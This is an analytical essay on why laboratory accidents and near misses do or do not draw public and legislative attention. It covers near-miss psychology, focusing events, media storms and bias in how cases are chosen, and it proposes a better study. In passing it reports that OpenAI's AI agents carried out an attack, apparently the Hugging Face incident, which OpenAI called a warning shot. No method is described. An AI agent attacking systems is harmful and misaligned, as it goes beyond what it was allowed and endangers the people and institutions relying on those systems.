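Some reassurance after a harmless event is rational. If someone thinks a procedure fails either 5% or 20% of the time and considers both equally likely, the average risk is 12.5%. One safe outcome should lower that average only to about 11.9%. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants were updating in this way and concluded that people came to feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

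A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) compared near misses that people saw as disasters that did not happen with those they saw as disasters that almost happened, in settings that included a hurricane, a cruise and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks after the first kind and more precautions after the second. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Dillon believes that the difference lies in how bad people imagine the consequences would be, and that their estimate of the likelihood changes little.

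Like the accident at Three Mile Island, a laboratory accident can be read as resilient (the safeguards worked) or vulnerable (a disaster nearly happened). The Federal Select Agent Program encourages the resilient reading in its annual reports, while OpenAI encouraged the vulnerable one when it called its agents' attack a warning shot. If the experiments apply here, the absence of casualties matters less than the reason people give for it.

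Later evidence is mixed. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people with information about near misses bought less flood insurance. Newswise reports a similar result for hurricane precautions, among risk professionals as well as the general public. But these studies used hypothetical scenarios and came from the same small group of researchers.

de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, had a real near miss to work with. They interviewed 871 Floridians by telephone as the hurricane approached in 2019, and questioned 255 of them again several months after it had missed Florida. People reported less worry the second time. But almost anyone would worry more with a major hurricane on the way than months later, so the survey cannot show that the near miss left people less worried than they had been before the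 storm. Only 12% of those approached for the first survey took part.

Other field studies point the other way. Dillon cites 1998 research on South Carolinians who evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm had only a minor effect on whether they evacuated for the next hurricane. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* covers Irish agricultural students, 106 of whom had had a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78% and 91% of those 106, depending on the hazard, rated the risk as higher. But students who already worry about farm machinery may notice more close calls, which would produce the same result.

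People may also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale for measuring that tendency. The researchers chose the questions from a longer list that they tested on 298 people online.

None of this research measured whether voters or legislators notice someone else's near miss. The ratings of the NASA manager come closest, because legislators also judge officials largely by results.

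### Frequency and "narrative numbing"

Of the cases in the table, the 2024 releases best fit the idea that people come to see frequent events as a statistic. The 2014 accidents count against it, because each new one made the others more newsworthy. Both cases make sense if attention depends on whether people hear about repeated events one by one or as a total.

*Catching Fire in the News* (2026), by the political scientist Amber Boydstun and her colleagues, explains heavy news coverage lasting at least a week by three ingredients, as summarised in UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*. "Heat" is a dramatic event, "fuel" is the surrounding political landscape, including similar recent news, and "oxygen" is free space on the news agenda together with attention from outside journalism. Repetition can therefore help a story get coverage, as when the anthrax accident supplied fuel for the smallpox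 vials two weeks later.

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* used Google Trends to follow public interest in 18 hurricanes over a year, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Interest was significantly lower in the two later periods. The paper suggests that the pandemic's flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation weakened the effect of later events and of the stories told about them, so the decline may not be evidence that repetition dulls attention.

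This differs from Birkland's suspicion that events lose their force when they become common. The study compares periods, not common hurricanes with rare ones. With six storms in each period, one or two unusually destructive hurricanes before the pandemic could explain much of the difference. Also, Google Trends reports searches for a topic as a share of all searches, so interest in hurricanes can appear to fall when people search more for other things.

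Even if the numbing is real, how far it extends to laboratories is doubtful. A general loss of attention since 2020 should have affected Irkutsk and Hugging Face too, yet both were in the news for weeks. Two cases can't disprove an average effect, and each might have drawn more coverage in 2015, but they show that an unfamiliar danger can still attract attention.

### Late disclosure and closed cases

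UNC's coronavirus incidents are the clearest example of late disclosure limiting public attention. The Texas A&M case counts against this explanation, since one infection there became a national scandal because it went undisclosed for fourteen months. Dugway had also been sending out live anthrax for about a decade before anyone announced it, and Congress still held a hearing.

The length of the delay therefore seems to matter less than whether regulators had already resolved the case, as they had at UNC and Wisconsin but not at Texas A&M or Dugway. Birkland describes a related tactic, in which opponents of change try to slow the debate after an event until alarm gives way to discussion of what a remedy would cost. A confidential reporting system can unintentionally have the same effect.

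The respirator hose incident in Wisconsin is an exception. It led to a bill three years after regulators had closed the matter, but by then the argument over the origin of COVID-19 had given legislators another reason to care about laboratory safety.

### Who speaks for the people exposed

After a plane crash or an oil spill, bereaved families, fishermen and environmental groups can keep public attention on the issue. The people who received health services after the 2024 releases had no organisation to represent them. They worked for many different institutions and probably did not know of one another. Most had little to campaign about, and those who did would have had to criticise their own employer.

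Laboratory workers who are exposed but not infected may still be harmed. University at Buffalo's *Survivors’ near-miss experiences on 9/11 linked to post-traumatic stress* (2019) describes people who had near misses, such as having a relative who had called in sick to a job in the World Trade Center. They reported more intrusive memories, which persisted over three years, and had higher rates of probable post-traumatic stress disorder. Direct exposure to the attacks mattered more. A week of quarantine after a needlestick may not have a comparable effect, but if it did, a record of infections would not show it.

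An organised group of victims may help an accident draw attention, but advocates with no personal stake can do the same. The 2014 accidents are the main evidence for this. The CDC staff who took antibiotics did not lead any campaign, and the Cambridge Working Group, whose members had not been exposed, pressed for a much larger change than those staff might have sought. In 1978, by contrast, laboratory staff had a union, ASTMS, that could speak for them, but it was still pressing for its main demands months after the outbreak.

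### Specialists and the word "routine"

The people who first describe a laboratory accident usually work in biosafety, and whether anyone else must be told depends on how they define it. According to Birkland, specialists normally handle many problems at once, while presidents and legislatures can take up only a few at a time, and an event can move a problem from the specialists to the politicians. The best example of a definition preventing that move is the loose hose in Wisconsin, which the university did not count as an exposure.

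Specialists' alarm does not guarantee public attention. In 2013 NIH threatened Kawaoka's grant over worries about his laboratory, but the public heard nothing about it for 18 months. Specialists can also choose to present an incident as part of a wider problem, as Frieden did when he told Congress that CDC's mistakes formed a pattern.

Calling an accident routine also has a drawback for the institution. DeLeo and colleagues observe that people responsible for a problem can shift blame from human failings to chance by claiming that nobody could have foreseen the event. A laboratory that describes needlesticks as a normal part of the work gives up that defence, because it has implied that they are foreseeable.

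Experts also seem to misread near misses much as other people do. NASA staff took part in the 2008 ratings. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that foam had broken off during at least seven shuttle launches before the launch that led to Columbia's destruction in 2003, and that NASA had treated those flights as successes. The same research found that NASA recognised near misses more readily when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

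### Advocates with a proposal

Dugway best fits the idea that an accident achieves little unless somebody has a proposal ready. It got wide coverage and a hearing, but the changes that followed were mostly technical. UNC is the strongest counterexample. Critics had been calling for limits on gain-of-function research for almost nine years when its incidents became public in 2020, but no hearing or rule followed. The attack on Hugging Face may prove to be another counterexample. Congress had bills ready and had passed none by December 2026, but it has until July 2028 to pass one.

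A ready policy proposal explains what happens after an accident gets attention better than it explains why the accident gets attention. The *New York Times* did not need a proposal to report on smallpox in a cardboard box. But advocates can create attention as well as use it. There was no story about Texas A&M until Hammond requested its records.

### Whether low attention is justified

Perhaps the public is right to ignore most laboratory exposures. American laboratories have reported about one illness for every 130 possible releases, no death among workers in regulated laboratories since 2003, and no illness outside them. Many exposures begin in a hospital that is trying to diagnose a patient, and no rule could eliminate them without also eliminating the diagnosis. Usually a worker notices the mistake, reports it, takes a drug and stays well.

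Attention also has drawbacks. Officials who spend a month on an accident that harmed nobody have less time for hazards that kill people every day. Laws written in alarm can be poorly targeted, like the Wisconsin bill, which defined dangerous pathogens broadly. Publicity may also discourage laboratories from reporting. Experience with the aviation system suggests that confidential reporting can help fix many small problems without publicity.

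Supporters of this view need evidence that laboratories detect most infections and that workers stay well because of safeguards rather than luck. Routine blood tests in a random sample of laboratories would help show how many infections go unnoticed. Regulators could also check whether the same failures recur at laboratories that have reported them.

The case for more attention depends on accidents that have not happened. Suppose that laboratories have two exposures a year to viruses that could cause a pandemic, that one exposure in 100 leads to infection, that one infection in 20 starts an outbreak nobody can contain, and that such an outbreak kills a million people. (All these figures are invented.) The chance of a pandemic in any year is then

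2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001

and the average toll is 1,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance of seeing no such outbreak in 22 years is 0.999^22, or about 98%. If only one infection in 2,000 escaped control, the average toll would be 10 deaths a year and the chance of 22 quiet years would be almost 100%. The American record since 2003 is about equally likely under both assumptions, so it gives no reason to prefer the lower figure.

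The case for paying more attention to laboratory exposures depends on how many involve pathogens that spread easily, and how often an infected worker passes one on. Of the six laboratory escapes of SARS or smallpox virus mentioned earlier, four led to further cases, though none infected more than about seventy people. This is some evidence that infections do spread from laboratories, but the sample is tiny, and escapes that infect only one person are easier to miss.

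Near misses can also seem more ominous than they are. Tinsley argued in 2023 that near misses come before many man-made disasters, perhaps most of them. That may be true even if very few near misses lead to disaster, because near misses are so much more common than disasters. The earlier shuttle flights do show that a short run of good outcomes is weak evidence of safety. Seven launches without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to 35% per launch, by the formula used for the 2024 releases.

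On present evidence, the public probably loses little by not hearing about each technician who has handled *Brucella* on an open bench. The same argument does not cover exposures to pathogens that spread between people, because the annual figures do not show how many occur. These exposures deserve closer scrutiny, but regulators could provide it without public attention if they have the information and the will to act on it.

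### What the choice of cases hides

Every case in the table except the typical release became known individually, because somebody fell ill, an institution announced it, or a journalist or campaigner investigated. Choosing cases this way can create patterns that do not exist among accidents in general.

Suppose that out of 1,000 accidents, 10 make somebody ill and 20 involve a scandal such as a cover-up, and the two are unrelated. If the public hears only about accidents with an illness or a scandal, every harmless accident it knows about will involve a scandal, although only 2% of all accidents do. Similarly, each harmless case that drew a strong response in 2014 or 2026 had something else remarkable about it, such as a famous pathogen or company. This does not show that such features make up for the lack of casualties, because accidents with the same features may also have passed unnoticed.

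Birkland's practice of judging how focal an event was from its effects also risks becoming circular if researchers know the outcome when they apply his criteria. The practice is not inherently circular, because the criteria concern features that an event has before anyone responds. But the anthrax accident of 2014, for example, looks rare partly because people at the time argued successfully that it was, and nobody made that argument about CDC's similar mistake in 2006.

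Boydstun and her colleagues reduced the problem by pairing similar stories, one of which led to a media storm while the other did not. They compared the climate activist Greta Thunberg, who had 144 news stories in her busiest week of 2019, with Mari Copeny, who campaigned over the water in Flint, Michigan, and never had more than seven in a week. An online appendix contains 13 such comparisons. The method shows what differed within each pair, but the researchers looked for those differences already knowing which story had succeeded.

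### Starting from the incident reports

A better study would start with accidents reported to the Federal Select Agent Program, before anyone knew which had made the news. Two people would score each accident on Birkland's criteria, using only the laboratory's first report and without seeing the institution's name or later coverage. They would also record their predictions of which accidents would draw attention. Other researchers would then count newspaper stories and Congressional Record entries, much as DeLeo and colleagues did for diseases. They would count for two years from each accident and, separately, for two years from its disclosure, to avoid missing accidents that were disclosed late, such as the one involving the Wisconsin hose.

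A simple random sample would be inefficient. If one accident in 200 received individual coverage (an invented rate), the 2,389 possible releases counted earlier would include about 12 covered accidents, and a sample of 240 would include about one. It would be more efficient to compare all the covered accidents with several hundred others drawn at random. Because the law keeps the reports confidential, program staff would probably have to match them with news stories and remove the names before giving researchers the data.

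This study would still leave out unreported accidents, so it could explain only which reported accidents attract attention. Jung (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, found that near misses in radiation oncology are not all processed and reported in the same way, and the same is probably true of laboratories.

The effects of late disclosure are also hard to separate from those of harmlessness, since the two usually occur together. If NIH decides to publish the incident forms it is now drafting, it could test the effect of delay by taking accidents in which nobody fell ill and randomly choosing which forms to release after two weeks and which after six months. If the forms published early drew no more coverage than the others, delay would be a poor explanation for the public's lack of interest.
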